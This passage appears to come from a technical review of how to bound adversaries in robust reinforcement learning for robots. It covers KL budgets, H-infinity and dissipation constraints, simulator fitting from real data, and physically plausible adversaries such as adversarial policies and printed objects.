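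Under attack, the alternating version did worse than the penalised version on every robot except Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the exact equilibrium of the game is a sharp point that two learning networks easily miss. With a penalty for unlikely perturbations, the adversary favours harmful perturbations without always choosing the worst, and the resulting equilibrium may be easier to reach.

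### Budgets and prices

Instead of charging for divergence, a designer can give the adversary a budget and forbid any distribution whose KL divergence from the prior exceeds ε. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a standard result that links the two. Written with a price c, it is

min over ν with D(ν, p) ≤ ε of E[V] = max over c > 0 of { −c ln E[ exp(−V/c) ] − cε }

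where V is the value of the next state, the expectation on the left is under ν, and the one on the right is under the prior. Kim and Sreenath write the formula with η = 1/c, which they call a temperature. The search over all distributions on the left becomes a search for one number on the right, and that number is the price at which the adversary would choose to spend exactly its budget.

With ε = 0.408 in the two-perturbation example, the right-hand side is about 3.7 at c = 2, 5.5 at c = 5 and 0.6 at c = 20. The maximum is at c = 5 and equals the expected return in the table for that value of c. Always choosing the harmful perturbation would take a budget of ln(1/0.1) = 2.303. Kim and Sreenath use the same reasoning to criticise methods that take the worst of m sampled outcomes, which requires a budget of ln m. With continuous outcomes, putting all the probability on a single one would take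 an infinite budget.

A fixed penalty coefficient and a fixed budget respond differently when rewards change. If the designer doubles every reward in the example and keeps the coefficient at 5, the probability of the harmful perturbation rises from 0.45 to 0.86. With a fixed budget of 0.408, it stays at 0.45, because the coefficient that matches this budget also doubles. The coefficient is in units of return, so a value of 4 can restrict the adversary heavily in one task and barely in another. A budget has no units, but the adversary uses all of it in every state, even where doing so barely lowers the return.

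Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, uses two budgets. One covers what happens at each step, and a small network predicts the matching temperature for each state and action. The other covers a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. Each simulator k has a prior weight ρₖ and a score hₖ, an estimate of how well the present policy does in it, and training uses it with a probability proportional to

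ρₖ exp(−β hₖ)

where the method adjusts β until the weights have used up the budget. This is the adversary's formula again, with β in place of 1/c.

Kim and Sreenath tested policies on a simulated Walker2d by multiplying mass, inertia, friction or motor torque by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas training had covered only 0.8 to 1.2. RAPO performed about as well as PPO inside the training range and declined much less outside it. Replacing the temperature network with a short numerical search made the policy less robust, as did training on the simulators at their prior weights. Plain PPO trained on the simulators at their prior weights lost the most performance outside the training range.

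They also simulated a quadrotor that carries a payload on a cable. The hardest test used a 0.5 kg payload on a 1 metre cable, both twice the largest values in training, with disturbances twice as strong. RAPO's tracking error was 9.4 cm, compared with 13.9 to 18.2 cm for four other methods. It never crashed, while the others crashed in 12% to 40% of episodes. The crash figures come from 20 episodes, so RAPO's true crash rate could be as high as 14%. The tracking errors exclude flights that crashed, which probably understates the other methods' errors.

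### A price on energy

H-infinity control needs no prior, because it measures a disturbance by its energy, the sum of its squared size over time. If the system starts at rest, a controller keeps the gain to λ or less when

Σ y² ≤ λ² Σ w² for every disturbance w

where y is the error at each step. Put another way, an adversary that earns the energy of the error and pays λ² for each unit of disturbance energy can never make a profit.

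Suppose an error follows yₜ₊₁ = a yₜ + wₜ, where the controller determines a and the adversary chooses wₜ. A steady push of 1 drives the error up to 1/(1 − a), which is 2 if a is 0.5 and 10 if a is 0.9. In the long run, the error then has 4 or 100 times the energy of the push, and no other disturbance achieves a higher ratio. If the adversary gains 1 for each unit of error energy and loses 25 for each unit of disturbance energy, it can come out ahead when a is 0.9 but not when a is 0.5.

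An energy penalty can also encode a prior over perturbations. If the prior is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the adversary shifts the mean by m without changing the spread, the KL divergence from the prior is m²/(2σ²). A penalty on this divergence therefore grows with the square of the shift, as energy does.

### Harm in proportion to the disturbance

In 2022, Zhai, Luo and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, brought this idea into adversarial training. Their concern was that an adversary learns to topple an unstable machine much faster than a protagonist learns to balance it. They required both players to respect

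E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½ ( λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖ )

on average over the states visited. F is a Lyapunov function, a non-negative measure of how disturbed the system is, s′ is the next state, and r is the signal that the disturbance should not be able to enlarge. Adding up the inequality over an episode cancels every F except the first and last, which leaves

Σ‖r‖ ≤ λ² Σ‖w‖ + 2F(s₀)

on average, where s₀ is the starting state. The total effect can therefore exceed a fixed multiple of the total disturbance only by an amount that depends on the start.

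During training, each player receives a penalty equal to α times any amount by which the left side of the inequality exceeds the right. The adversary is therefore penalised for destabilising the system, but using more force reduces the penalty, because a larger ‖w‖ makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The method thus penalises harm out of proportion to the force, and the force itself still has a cap set by hand.

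The trained system does not fully match the theory. Control engineers use an error for r, but Zhai and colleagues use the reward, which the protagonist tries to increase. They also fit F to estimates of how much better an action is than average. These estimates can be negative, but the theorem requires F to be non-negative. The formal guarantee therefore probably does not apply to the trained system, which leaves test results as the evidence for the method.

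In simulation, they trained policies with normal masses and then rescaled the masses of two body parts, each to ten values between 0.1 and 1.9 times normal. A policy passed one of the 100 combinations if it failed in fewer than 2% of episodes. The table shows the percentage of combinations passed.

| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
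| Adversary with a force cap only | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Mixed actions | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Random masses from the test range | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The constrained method came first on three tasks and a close second on the pendulum, where the winning method had trained on the test masses. When Zhai and colleagues raised the force cap in steps from 1.3 to 5.8, training without the constraint failed on both pendulums, while training with it still worked against stronger adversaries. Changing the cap made little difference on HalfCheetah, and results on Hopper fluctuated under both methods.

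Zhai and colleagues then put a controller trained in simulation on a real quadcopter without further training. The quadcopter flew through two racing gates with no payload and with payloads of 63.3 and 98.68 grams. The learned controller's error in turning speed was 39% lower in pitch and 63% lower in roll than a conventional PID controller's, but 40% higher in yaw. The policy therefore transferred to hardware, but the flights don't measure how much the constraint contributed, because none of the other learned controllers flew on the real quadcopter.

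### Cost divided by disturbance

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid choosing a price by having the adversary maximise a ratio:

J = (expected discounted cost) / (expected discounted sum of ‖w‖²)

The logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of the cost minus the logarithm of the energy, so the adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the energy. Doubling a force quadruples its energy, so the adversary gains from doubling it only if the cost more than quadruples. For a fixed adversary, the protagonist's task is still to reduce the cost.

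If the adversary maximizes the ratio itself, it can do best by hardly pushing at all. For example, if the cost were 1 + 2w², the ratio would be 2 + 1/w², which grows as w shrinks. H-infinity control avoids this by assuming that the system starts from rest, so no disturbance means no error. Lee and Lee's algorithm, CoDRA, divides each part of the update by 1 plus an estimate from the current batch of samples, which weakens the penalty on very small disturbances. They also keep hand-set force limits and state that the method has no formal H-infinity guarantee.

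The tests of CoDRA used two simulated pendulums, with 20 training runs per method. On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty, CoDRA's average cost without any push was 0.08, while the best of six other methods had 0.91. Under a constant push of 4, CoDRA had a cost of 2.63 and fell in 8% of episodes. The next lowest cost, 5.13, came from training against an adversary with the same force limit but no charge. At a push of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, the two costs were closer, at 7.29 and 8.01, and CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes.

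On the single pendulum, where a fall does not end the episode, CoDRA had no advantage. Without a push, its cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for the uncharged adversary. Under the largest push, the costs were 34.14 and 28.48, respectively. Neither difference was statistically clear. Lee and Lee suggest that the charge helps most where an uncharged adversary would do the most damage to training, but two small simulated tasks are weak evidence for this.

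### Whether the prior describes reality

All the methods that use a prior need it to be about right. The formula multiplies prior probabilities, so a perturbation whose prior probability is zero stays at zero whatever the penalty, however harmful the perturbation is. If the designer of the cart left out trolley bumps, the adversary will never use one. RAPO's good results outside its training range therefore show that the policy generalised well. The KL budget does not explain them, because it cannot move probability to simulators missing from the collection.

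With a uniform prior on a ball, the radius must still be set by hand. The adversary's distribution is proportional to exp(−Q/c) inside the ball and zero outside it. Nakanishi and colleagues mention this in 2024 to show that their framework includes the older limits, and their 2025 experiments use such a prior with the usual radii. The penalty makes the adversary less extreme within the ball but does not determine how large the ball should be.

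A Gaussian prior has no hard boundary, but its standard deviation plays the role of the radius. If pushes on the cart have a standard deviation of 3 N, the probability of a push of more than 12 N in a given direction is about 3 in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 2 N, it is about 1 in a billion. This modest change makes such pushes 32,000 times less likely, and the adversary's formula keeps the whole factor. Measurements can determine the middle of a distribution fairly well, but harmful perturbations are often in the tail, where measurements are scarce.

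A prior that treats each reading's noise as independent penalizes the adversary too heavily for lasting errors. It gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ to 20 readings in a row that are all more than one standard deviation too high, but a badly calibrated sensor routinely produces such runs. An adversary that imitates this sensor is penalized again at every step for a single fault. RAPO suits lasting errors better because it weights whole simulators, and each simulator keeps its parameters for an entire episode.

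Even a perfect prior describes only how likely each perturbation is, so the adversary may still choose ones that no policy can survive. Suppose the protagonist on the cart braces for 12 N and scores 140 when the motor can counter the push and 14 when it can't, and the prior gives pushes above 12 N a probability of 0.001. At c = 50, the adversary chooses such a push in 1.2% of episodes. At c = 10, it does so in 99.7%, and training collapses much as it did under the 50 N cap. So c must be high enough to outweigh the protagonist's loss on an unsolvable task, unless the adversary also receives a separate penalty for choosing one.

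## Estimating the limits from real-world data

Hand-chosen radii and priors both depend on the designer's judgement of how the real system behaves, but measurements can replace part of that judgement. The designer collects data from the physical system, estimates its transition probabilities or physical parameters, and restricts the adversary to values that are plausible given the data. The aim is to estimate the realistic set, not the feasible one.

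### Confidence sets around transition probabilities

Suppose that in one particular state, after one particular action, the pole on the invented cart falls with an unknown probability p. The designer repeats the situation n times and finds that the pole falls in a share p̂ of the trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, limits how far this share is likely to be from the truth:

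P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

which is 0.136 for 100 samples and 0.0136 for 10,000. A hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller. The interval from p̂ − ε to p̂ + ε is a 95% confidence set. If the adversary may choose any p in it, the guarantee that Grand-Clément proves for random data applies, and the policy reaches its computed worst-case return on the real cart with a probability of at least 95%.

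The 95% describes how often the method works. If many designers collected fresh data and computed an interval in this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true p, whatever p is. To compute a Bayesian credible set, the designer starts from a prior distribution over p, updates it with the data, and keeps a region that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The 95% is then the probability that p lies in that region, given the data and the prior.

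| Trials | Falls | 95% confidence interval (Hoeffding) | 95% credible interval (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 to 0.236 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.086 to 0.114 | 0.094 to 0.106 |

Most of the difference in width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but loose. An exact confidence interval for 10 falls in 100 runs goes from 0.05 to 0.18, close to the credible interval. The choice between the two kinds of interval matters more when the prior is strong. If the designer's prior carries as much weight as 200 earlier trials with 2 falls, the credible interval after the same 100 runs goes from about 0.02 to 0.065, which excludes the observed fall rate of 10%. Using this prior improves the estimate if the earlier trials used the same kind of cart, but is a mistake otherwise.

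Covering all the cart's states and actions takes far more data. If the designer divides each of the four state quantities into ten levels and allows two actions, there are 20,000 state-action pairs, and sampling each 100 times takes 2 million transitions. For all the intervals to hold at once with 95% probability, each is allowed a failure probability of only 0.05/20,000, which raises the radius at 100 samples from 0.136 to 0.26. An adversary that may choose separately for each pair (rectangularity) can then use the worst end of every interval at once.

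A confidence radius also accounts only for uncertainty about the system that produced the data. The designer needs a further allowance for later changes, such as a bearing wearing out. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treat these two allowances separately. Their learner has K recorded trajectories from one environment and must perform well in nearby ones. It uses the data to estimate the centre of the admissible set, and the learning error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The designer sets the radius in advance, and it does not depend on K.

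Knowledge of the system's structure can still make such a set smaller. Liu and Xu assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known patterns, and they let the adversary change only the weights. Their example has three possible next states and two equally weighted patterns, and the adversary may change the weights by up to 1/8 in total variation distance. The admissible set is a short line segment. The smallest ordinary ball that covers this segment has radius 0.1 and also contains probabilities that no mixture of the two patterns could produce.

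### Fitting a simulator to real trajectories

A physics simulator supplies much more structure. If only the cart's mass and friction are unknown, every recorded transition helps estimate the same two numbers. Engineers did this long before deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes work from 1995 that added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning, arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot. In 2006, another group narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by repeatedly generating models and choosing among them based on the robot's recent states and actions.

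SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues introduced in 2018, made a similar loop part of domain randomisation. The designer starts with a Gaussian distribution over the simulator's parameters and trains a policy on draws from it. The policy then runs on the real robot and in simulators with different parameters. SimOpt compares the trajectories and moves the Gaussian towards the parameters that best matched the real ones, with a cap on how far it may move in one round. Then the cycle repeats. The method worked on two robot tasks, swinging a peg into a hole and opening a cabinet drawer. Because each round uses the current policy, the new data come from the situations that this policy gets into. However, partly trained policies have to run on real hardware, which takes time and can be dangerous.

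Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, objected that a single Gaussian cannot represent complicated dependencies between parameters. They wanted the full posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as

posterior(θ | real data) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(real data | θ)

A simulator can produce trajectories for any θ, but it usually offers no way to calculate their likelihood. BayesSim therefore draws many values of θ, runs the simulator with each, and summarises every run by a few statistics, such as the average change in each state quantity and how strongly those changes correlate with the actions. A network learns to predict θ from these statistics. The network outputs a mixture of Gaussians, so it can represent more than one explanation of the data. The designer then enters the statistics of the real trajectories to get the posterior.

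In one test, a simulated cart balanced a pole of unknown mass and length. After 1,000 training simulations, the posterior had several peaks, because a long, light pole and a short, heavy one produced similar motion. Ramos and colleagues report the densities as logarithms. After conversion, the posterior density at the true mass was about 2.6, compared with 0.53 under the uniform prior. At the true length, it was 0.54, compared with 0.53. The data thus gave almost no information about the length on its own, probably because a suitable mass could compensate for many different lengths.

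Such dependencies matter when an adversary chooses the parameters. Suppose the recordings show only that mass times length is about 0.5 kg·m, with the mass between 0.25 and 1 kg and the length between 0.5 and 2 m. A designer who gives the adversary these two ranges separately also admits a pole of 1 kg and 2 m. Its product is 2 kg·m, four times what the recordings support, and an adversary seeking to do damage may well pick it. It is safer to admit only the combinations inside a credible region of the joint posterior, or to use the posterior as the adversary's prior and penalize unlikely choices.

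Ramos and colleagues used the posterior for domain randomisation, training a simulated arm to move a puck across a table with unknown friction. When the arm could keep pushing and correct its errors, training on friction drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 1.0 worked very well. When the arm had only one chance to slide the puck to a target beyond its reach, this wide range worked poorly, and training on the posterior gave higher rewards near the true friction. A wide range therefore hurts performance more when the policy cannot correct its errors. In all of these tests, the "real" data came from a simulator with hidden parameters. The tests show that BayesSim can recover parameters when the simulator's equations are right, but not how well it works when they are wrong.

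Neural posterior domain randomisation (Muratore et al., 2021) takes the same approach but replaces the Gaussian mixture with a normalising flow, a more flexible network. Like SimOpt, it alternates between inference and policy training.

DROPO, by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, needs no new runs on the robot at all. It works from a fixed log of real transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. For a candidate Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, it draws simulator parameters ξ and calculates how probable the logged next states are under them. It then looks for the Gaussian that maximises

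Σ over the log of ln( E[ P(s′ | s, a, ξ) ] ), with ξ drawn from N(μ, Σ)

DROPO's search needs no gradients from the simulator, so it works with closed commercial software. The covariance sets the width of the randomisation, which the designer would otherwise choose by hand. In standard benchmarks, DROPO transferred better than BayesSim, uniform randomisation, and DROID, an earlier method that matches the simulator to a single human demonstration.

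### Where the fitted distribution ends up

Domain randomisation can work without any real data. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that under mild conditions it can come close to the best policy for the real system, especially if the policy has memory. But their bound on the remaining loss grows quickly with the number of candidate simulators. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tightened the bound, and their version grows with the cube of that number when the candidates are clearly distinguishable. Ten times as many candidates then raise the bound more than a thousandfold. The true loss may be far below the bound, but the bound's growth is a reason to use real data to narrow the range of candidates.

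Fickinger and colleagues then proved that, as the log grows, a distribution fitted in DROPO's way converges to the true parameters and its covariance shrinks to zero. Eventually, almost all of its probability lies within any distance of the true parameters, however small.

The main assumptions are that the real system is one of the simulators in the family and that the log identifies it, meaning that no other Gaussian over parameters gives the same transition probabilities in the logged situations. The proof also requires bounded parameter ranges, transition probabilities that change continuously with the parameters, and a positive probability for every logged transition under every candidate. Under these assumptions, the estimate converges in probability, so the chance of an error above any fixed size approaches zero as the log grows. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate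 as the Gaussian changes, the estimate converges almost surely, meaning that, with probability one, the error eventually stays below any fixed size.

A small example shows why the fitted spread falls to zero. Suppose each step changes the real cart's speed by a fixed amount ξ plus noise with a variance of 0.04, and the simulator has the same noise. If the designer randomises ξ with variance τ², the simulated changes have a variance of 0.04 + τ². The real changes have a variance of 0.04, so the best fit is τ² = 0.

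If the simulator's noise is too small, with a variance of 0.01, the best fit is τ² = 0.03. This gives ξ a standard deviation of 0.17, although the real ξ never varies. The fitted distribution reproduces the speed changes perfectly, but its width comes only from the noise missing from the simulator. So a designer can treat the fitted covariance as a range of realistic values only if they know that the rest of the simulator is right.

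The log may also contain too little information to identify the parameters. For example, data from a cart that has only moved slowly reveal little about air resistance. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the estimate approaches a set of distributions that all explain the logged situations equally well, so no method could choose between them without other information. The whole set would be the natural starting point for robust training, because every member is consistent with the data. But fitting produces only one member, and Fickinger and colleagues state that they cannot give the set's size without further assumptions, so a designer cannot learn from the theorem how large an admissible set the log supports. The convergence results also don't establish how many transitions a robot needs.

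### Limits on learned models

If no good physics simulator exists, a neural network can learn the transition probabilities directly from the log. Such a network may be accurate where the log has many examples and badly wrong elsewhere, and a policy trained in it can learn to exploit the errors. In 2022, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes proposed an adversarial answer, RAMBO. The adversary alters the network itself to lower the protagonist's return, but it must keep predicting the logged transitions almost as well as before. In theory, the admissible set is

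A = { P : average distance between P and the fitted model over the log ≤ ξ }

where ξ is now a radius. In practice, RAMBO trains the network on its ordinary prediction loss plus a small multiple of the protagonist's expected return, so the network learns to fit the data and to be a hard environment at the same time.

The limit is an average over the log, so it is tight in common situations and loose in rare ones. Suppose ξ is 0.01 in total variation distance, and 1% of the cart's log comes from the last few centimetres of its track. If the adversary changes the model only there, it can change the probabilities by 0.01/0.01 = 1, which allows any outcome. The adversary has no limit in places that the log never reached.

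This freedom harms training less than a 50 N cap on pushes does, because the protagonist can avoid the end of the track but not a push that the adversary may apply anywhere. The protagonist learns to stay where there are data, provided that it can do the task there. RAMBO's tests used simulated benchmark tasks, and the log came from the same environment as the final test, so the results apply to errors caused by missing data but not to changes in the robot since the recording.

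Several simulators can also reveal doubtful regions by disagreeing. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement as a safety penalty, without an adversary. The task has a reward and a separate cost, such as for collisions, and the expected discounted cost must stay within a budget d. As the paper proves,

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance between simulated and real next states

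where L measures how sharply the future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. At a discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors in each step can add up to a large underestimate of the cost.

Nobody can measure how far a simulator is from reality without real data. SPiDR therefore draws n simulators with different parameters and uses each to predict the next state. It sums the variance of the predictions over the state's components, multiplies the sum by a weight λ that the designer chooses, and adds the result to the cost. If three simulators predict that a car will be at 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 m, the variance is 0.0001. If they predict 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 m because the car is skidding, the variance is 0.04, or 400 times as large. To stay within the budget, the policy has to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends strongly on the unknown parameters.

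The hardware tests used a fast remote-controlled car, with five trials per policy, and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR policies stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the ordinary policy drove too fast and overshot its target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, though it ran with its default settings. In simulation, using eight or more simulators kept every tested task within the cost limit and added little computing time.

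These are among the better results on real hardware for any method of limiting uncertainty, but the designers chose the range of simulator parameters instead of estimating it from real data. A natural next step would be to draw the simulators from a posterior fitted to real data. However, if the posterior shrinks to a point, the simulators all make the same predictions, and the penalty vanishes whether or not the point is correct. The safety theorem also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the true error. This may not hold if every simulator omits the cogging of a real motor, because their predictions can then agree and still be wrong.

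*Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned simulator to set the size of the perturbations. The simulator learns a covariance along with each prediction, and training adds Gaussian noise with that covariance to the predicted state, so the perturbations are larger where the prediction is more uncertain. The policy learns to prefer actions that do better than the average over a group of perturbed states, so a single bad draw does not make it avoid a profitable action. The method uses an adversary only in fitting the simulator, to put extra weight on the actions with the largest prediction errors.

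Cao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of supply-chain records, the largest with about 165,000 entries. On that set, perturbations reduced the average return in the worst 5% of cases from 0.67 to 0.53 for the method on which Sim2Act builds, while Sim2Act scored 0.61 under perturbation. One of the two kinds of test noise came from the same learned covariance as the training noise, and the other was arbitrary. Neither came from changes in a real supply chain, so the results support the training method more than the claim that the learned covariance matches real disturbances.

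### When a good fit misleads

All these methods infer what is realistic from what fits the data, and rare events are the most obvious reason to doubt that inference. If the cart's designer has logged 10,000 pushes without a trolley bump, the probability of a bump could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is about one bump a month at 100 pushes a day. Future pushes may also be stronger than any in the log. Even if the distribution of pushes stays the same, there is an even chance that the next 100 will include one stronger than all of the first 100. An admissible set that ends at the logged maximum is therefore likely to be too small.

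Logs also reflect how people operated the machine. A careful operator avoids skids, so the log contains few of them, but a learning policy may skid round corners if that is the fastest way. The simulator's predictions of those skids are then based on little data.

A subtler problem is that a fitted parameter can absorb an error from another part of the simulator. Delays are a common source, because most simulators carry out a command at once, and real mechanical parts do not, as Da and colleagues point out. Suppose the cart has a mass m of 1 kg and its motor responds after a delay d of 0.05 seconds. After T seconds under a constant force F, starting from rest and without friction, the real cart has travelled

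½ (F/m) (T − d)²

A simulator without a delay predicts ½ (F/m̂) T² for a cart of mass m̂. The two distances agree if

m̂ = m × ( T / (T − d) )²

so trials of half a second give a mass of 1.23 kg. The simulator now reproduces the final position in those trials exactly, with a cart 23% too heavy.

More data of the same kind make the designer more confident in the wrong value. If each trial gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, the 95% interval runs from 1.21 to 1.25 kg after 100 trials and from 1.233 to 1.237 kg after 10,000. The true mass is far outside both intervals. They are correct for the best-fitting mass in a simulator without a delay, but the designer wanted the true mass. Fickinger and colleagues find more generally that if the real system is outside the family of simulators, the estimate still converges, but to whichever distribution fits best.

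The spread of repeated fits does not reveal the error. A common way to measure uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws new logs of the same size from the original log, with repeats allowed, and fits a simulator to each. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, show that such a group of simulators can help a designer choose between learning algorithms when data are scarce (one of their tests used a log of 25 observations). But they assume that the log and the later deployment come from the same environment, and they note that the group's spread reflects only the limited sample and vanishes as the data grow. In the delayed-motor example, the bootstrap fits would all cluster around 1.23 kg.

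If the simulator's predictions are right, a wrong mass does no harm as long as the robot keeps moving as it did in the log. But a policy that balances a pole reverses the force many times a second, and then a delay has effects that extra mass does not. The simulated cart is sluggish but responds immediately, so the protagonist may learn rapid corrections that arrive too late on the real cart.

### Margins, wider models and stopping

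The simplest remedy is to add a margin. Widening the estimate of 1.23 kg by 25% in each direction gives a range from 0.93 to 1.54 kg, which includes the true mass. The wider range still doesn't account for a delay, because a margin guards against wrong parameter values but not against missing effects. The size of the margin is also another limit that has to be set by hand. A large margin can ruin training. On the invented cart, adding 60% to the measured 8 N raises the cap above what the motor can withstand.

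A better margin comes from predictions on new experiments that differ from those used for the fit. With 2-second trials, the formula gives a fitted mass of 1.05 kg, compared with 1.23 kg from half-second trials. The cart's mass did not change, so the disagreement reveals a fault in the simulator that more half-second trials would not have shown. The delay makes both estimates too high, so the admissible set should not be the range from 1.05 to 1.23 kg, which excludes the true mass.

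The designer can instead widen the family of simulators by adding the delay as a parameter. The admissible set grows at first, because the half-second trials alone fit a curve of combinations, including 1.23 kg with no delay, 1 kg with 0.05 seconds and 0.79 kg with 0.1 seconds. Adding the 2-second trials leaves only 1 kg with 0.05 seconds. A wider family therefore needs more varied data, not just more data. It also helps only with effects that the designer has thought of. The random torque networks of Cha and colleagues can account for some of the others, but data from the robot do not set their size.

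Fresh data from the current policy, such as the repeated real runs in SimOpt, can also expose errors in situations missing from the original log. Waiting for rare events takes too long, so the designer can stage them, for example by pushing a trolley into the cart, or add them to the admissible set by hand.

A policy can also stop when it meets conditions that its data don't cover. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this for imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert. They point out that even unlimited demonstrations from the training environment cannot show what the expert would do in states that occur only in a new environment. Their method collects several policies that all match the demonstrations and stops at the first state where one of them disagrees with the policy in control. They prove that it rarely stops in the training environment and that,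 until it stops, it does nearly as well as the expert in the new one. The method needs recordings of the expert's states in the new environment, but not of its actions. It also assumes that stopping is acceptable, as it usually is for a delivery robot that can wait for help. A drone in mid-air would need a controller that can at least land it.

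## Deriving the limits from a description of what is realistic

Designers know things about the world that a robot's logs don't contain. For example, they know that a gust of wind can tilt a drone but cannot delete a tree from its camera image. They can use this knowledge to describe what is realistic, either in writing or by training a model on normal scenes, and then limit the adversary to perturbations that fit the description. The description can still be too broad or too narrow.

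### Pixel noise, a cloud and a pedestrian

With camera images, a limit on distance alone has both flaws. In an invented example, a delivery robot approaches a crossing, and its camera records each pixel's brightness from 0 to 255. The sunlit road has a brightness of 200 and a pedestrian's coat 160. The adversary may change each pixel by up to 15.

| Image | Road | Coat | Largest change | Could it occur? |
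|---|---|---|---|---|
| True image | 200 | 160 | 0 | Yes |
| Alternate pixels 15 brighter and 15 darker | 185 and 215 | 145 and 175 | 15 | No |
| A cloud cuts the light by 30% | 140 | 112 | 60 | Yes |
| The pedestrian blends into the road | 180 | 180 | 20 | No |

The admissible set includes the noise pattern, which no light or ordinary camera fault would produce, but not the cloud. The designer would have to raise the radius to 60 to include the cloud. But a radius of 20 already lets the adversary make the pedestrian vanish, so no radius includes the cloud and keeps the pedestrian visible.

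A description of the lighting works better here. Under the rule

new image = g × true image, with g between 0.7 and 1.2

the adversary picks one number for the whole image. It can produce the cloud with g = 0.7, but it cannot produce the noise pattern, and the coat stays 20% darker than the road whatever g is. The rule still forbids a shadow that falls across half of the image.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly show that noise of up to 15/255 in a driving simulator made the camera image look plainly unnatural but left every pedestrian in place. Da and colleagues describe how designers who train on images commonly vary the lighting, textures and camera position. Varying too many features too strongly can destabilise training.

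### Acting through a body

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) let the adversary act only by moving its own body. They point out that pedestrians and other drivers can change what a car's camera records, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. This constraint needs no radius, because the adversary only chooses a movement and the simulator computes the consequences that the other player observes.

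In one of their games, a simulated humanoid runs for a finish line while a second humanoid tries to stop it. The runner's policy was already trained and stayed fixed, so the adversary faced an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the runner as part of its environment. A normal opponent stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. The adversary stopped it in 86%, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. The adversary lay contorted on the ground throughout, and observing its position made the runner act badly.

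Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the runner a fixed, typical position for the adversary instead of its real one. The runner then won 99% of episodes. This result also shows that the adversary's behaviour is feasible, since a policy exists that can beat it. Ignoring the opponent does not work in general, because the same blinded runner lost to the normal opponent in 78% of episodes.

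The rules of a game can limit the adversary's options further. In a sumo game, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won less often than normal opponents did.

This description allows behaviour that is physically possible but very rare. For example, a human player has no reason to lie down in a running game until someone discovers that it works. Training against one such adversary also leaves the agent vulnerable to others. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, it learned to beat the first adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physically getting in the runner's way.

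Mandlekar and colleagues were already aiming for physical plausibility in adversarial training in 2017. Gleave and colleagues group this work with that of Pinto and colleagues, in which the adversary pushes on the robot or changes parameters such as friction. A physical description determines where the adversary can apply force but not how much. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), the adversary can push a four-legged robot only on its base, with at most 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, a limit the designers still had to choose. They fine-tuned the controller on the learned attacks and then trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The new adversary also succeeded, mostly by pushing toward one side.

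### Objects that someone could print

An adversary can also act through an object that it leaves in the scene. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, attacked a robot that uses a camera on its wrist to reach for a target such as a soup can. The shape of the adversarial object is fixed, and the adversary chooses only its surface pattern T. Each update is

T ← clip( T − η g/‖g‖, 0, 1 )

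where g is the direction in which the pattern becomes less effective, η is the step size, and "clip" keeps every colour value between 0 and 1, the range that an image file can hold. The adversary averages g over many camera positions, so the pattern has to work while the robot moves. Lee and colleagues took the starting positions only from cases in which the robot reached its goal without interference. This also keeps out tasks that were impossible from the start.

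They then printed the patterns, placed the objects in front of a real Fetch robot, and ran 30 trials for each row of the table.

| Setting | Object | Robot drawn to the object: simulation | Robot drawn to the object: real | Goal missed: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can as target | Cube | 72% | 60% | 73% |
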